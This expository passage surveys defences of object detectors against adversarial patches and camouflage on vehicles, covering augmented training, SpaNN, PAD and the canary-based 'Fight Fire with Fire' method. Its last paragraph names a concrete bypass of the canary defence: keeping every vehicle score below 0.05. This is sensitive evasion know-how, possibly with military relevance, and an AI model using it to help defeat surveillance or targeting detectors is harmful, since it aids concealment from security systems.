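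Training can recover part of these losses. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs, which raised mAP on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8% to 69.9%. Drawing black bars over 20% to 40% of each training image raised it to 62.6%. Neither change reduced performance on bare vehicles. The black bars are especially relevant to certificates because masking defences also rely on the detector recognising partly blanked objects. Nobody has measured whether such training raises certified recall for detectors.

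The lack of optimisation can't provide a certificate by itself, since the definition of R doesn't depend on the maker's intentions, but it can support a statistical claim. If a detector finds the vehicle in all of 100 independent photographs of ordinary camouflage, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of vehicles under the same conditions. This may be more useful in practice than a certificate that covers one object in ten, but it doesn't apply to a new type of net, another season or an opponent who starts to optimise.

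### Defences tested on several patches

Defences without a proof can handle several patches with less computation. SpaNN, an attack detector that Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed, needs the same amount of computation however many patches there are. It marks the places where the response of the network's first layer exceeds a threshold, repeats this for many thresholds, and records how the marked places cluster. A small second network then classifies the image as attacked or clean from these records.

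SpaNN recognised attacks on object detectors with at least 86.13% accuracy for every number of patches tested, so it was wrong up to about one time in seven. The researchers also tested it against an attacker who knew the defence. These results are not a guarantee, because SpaNN's second network was trained on example attacks, and another attacker may use different ones. Plain squares or ordinary netting, for instance, may not produce the dense clusters of strong responses that SpaNN detects.

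The same caution applies to PAD, whose good results against two patches come from a single known attack.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, let the defender add patches too. Their "canary" is a picture of an object, such as a zebra, that the detector should find in a clean image but miss near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the system raises an alarm. A "woodpecker" patch is meant to make the hidden object visible to the detector again. The defender varies the pictures and their positions at random so that the attacker can't prepare for them. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image. In tests on 688 images, attackers who knew the defence could not bypass it completely.

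However, the defence relies on boxes that the detector almost reported to position the canary. For the YOLO detectors, these are boxes with a score above 0.05. If there are none, the defence places no canary and treats the image as clean. A pattern that pushes every score for the vehicle below 0.05 therefore raises no alarm, however many canaries the defender has prepared.
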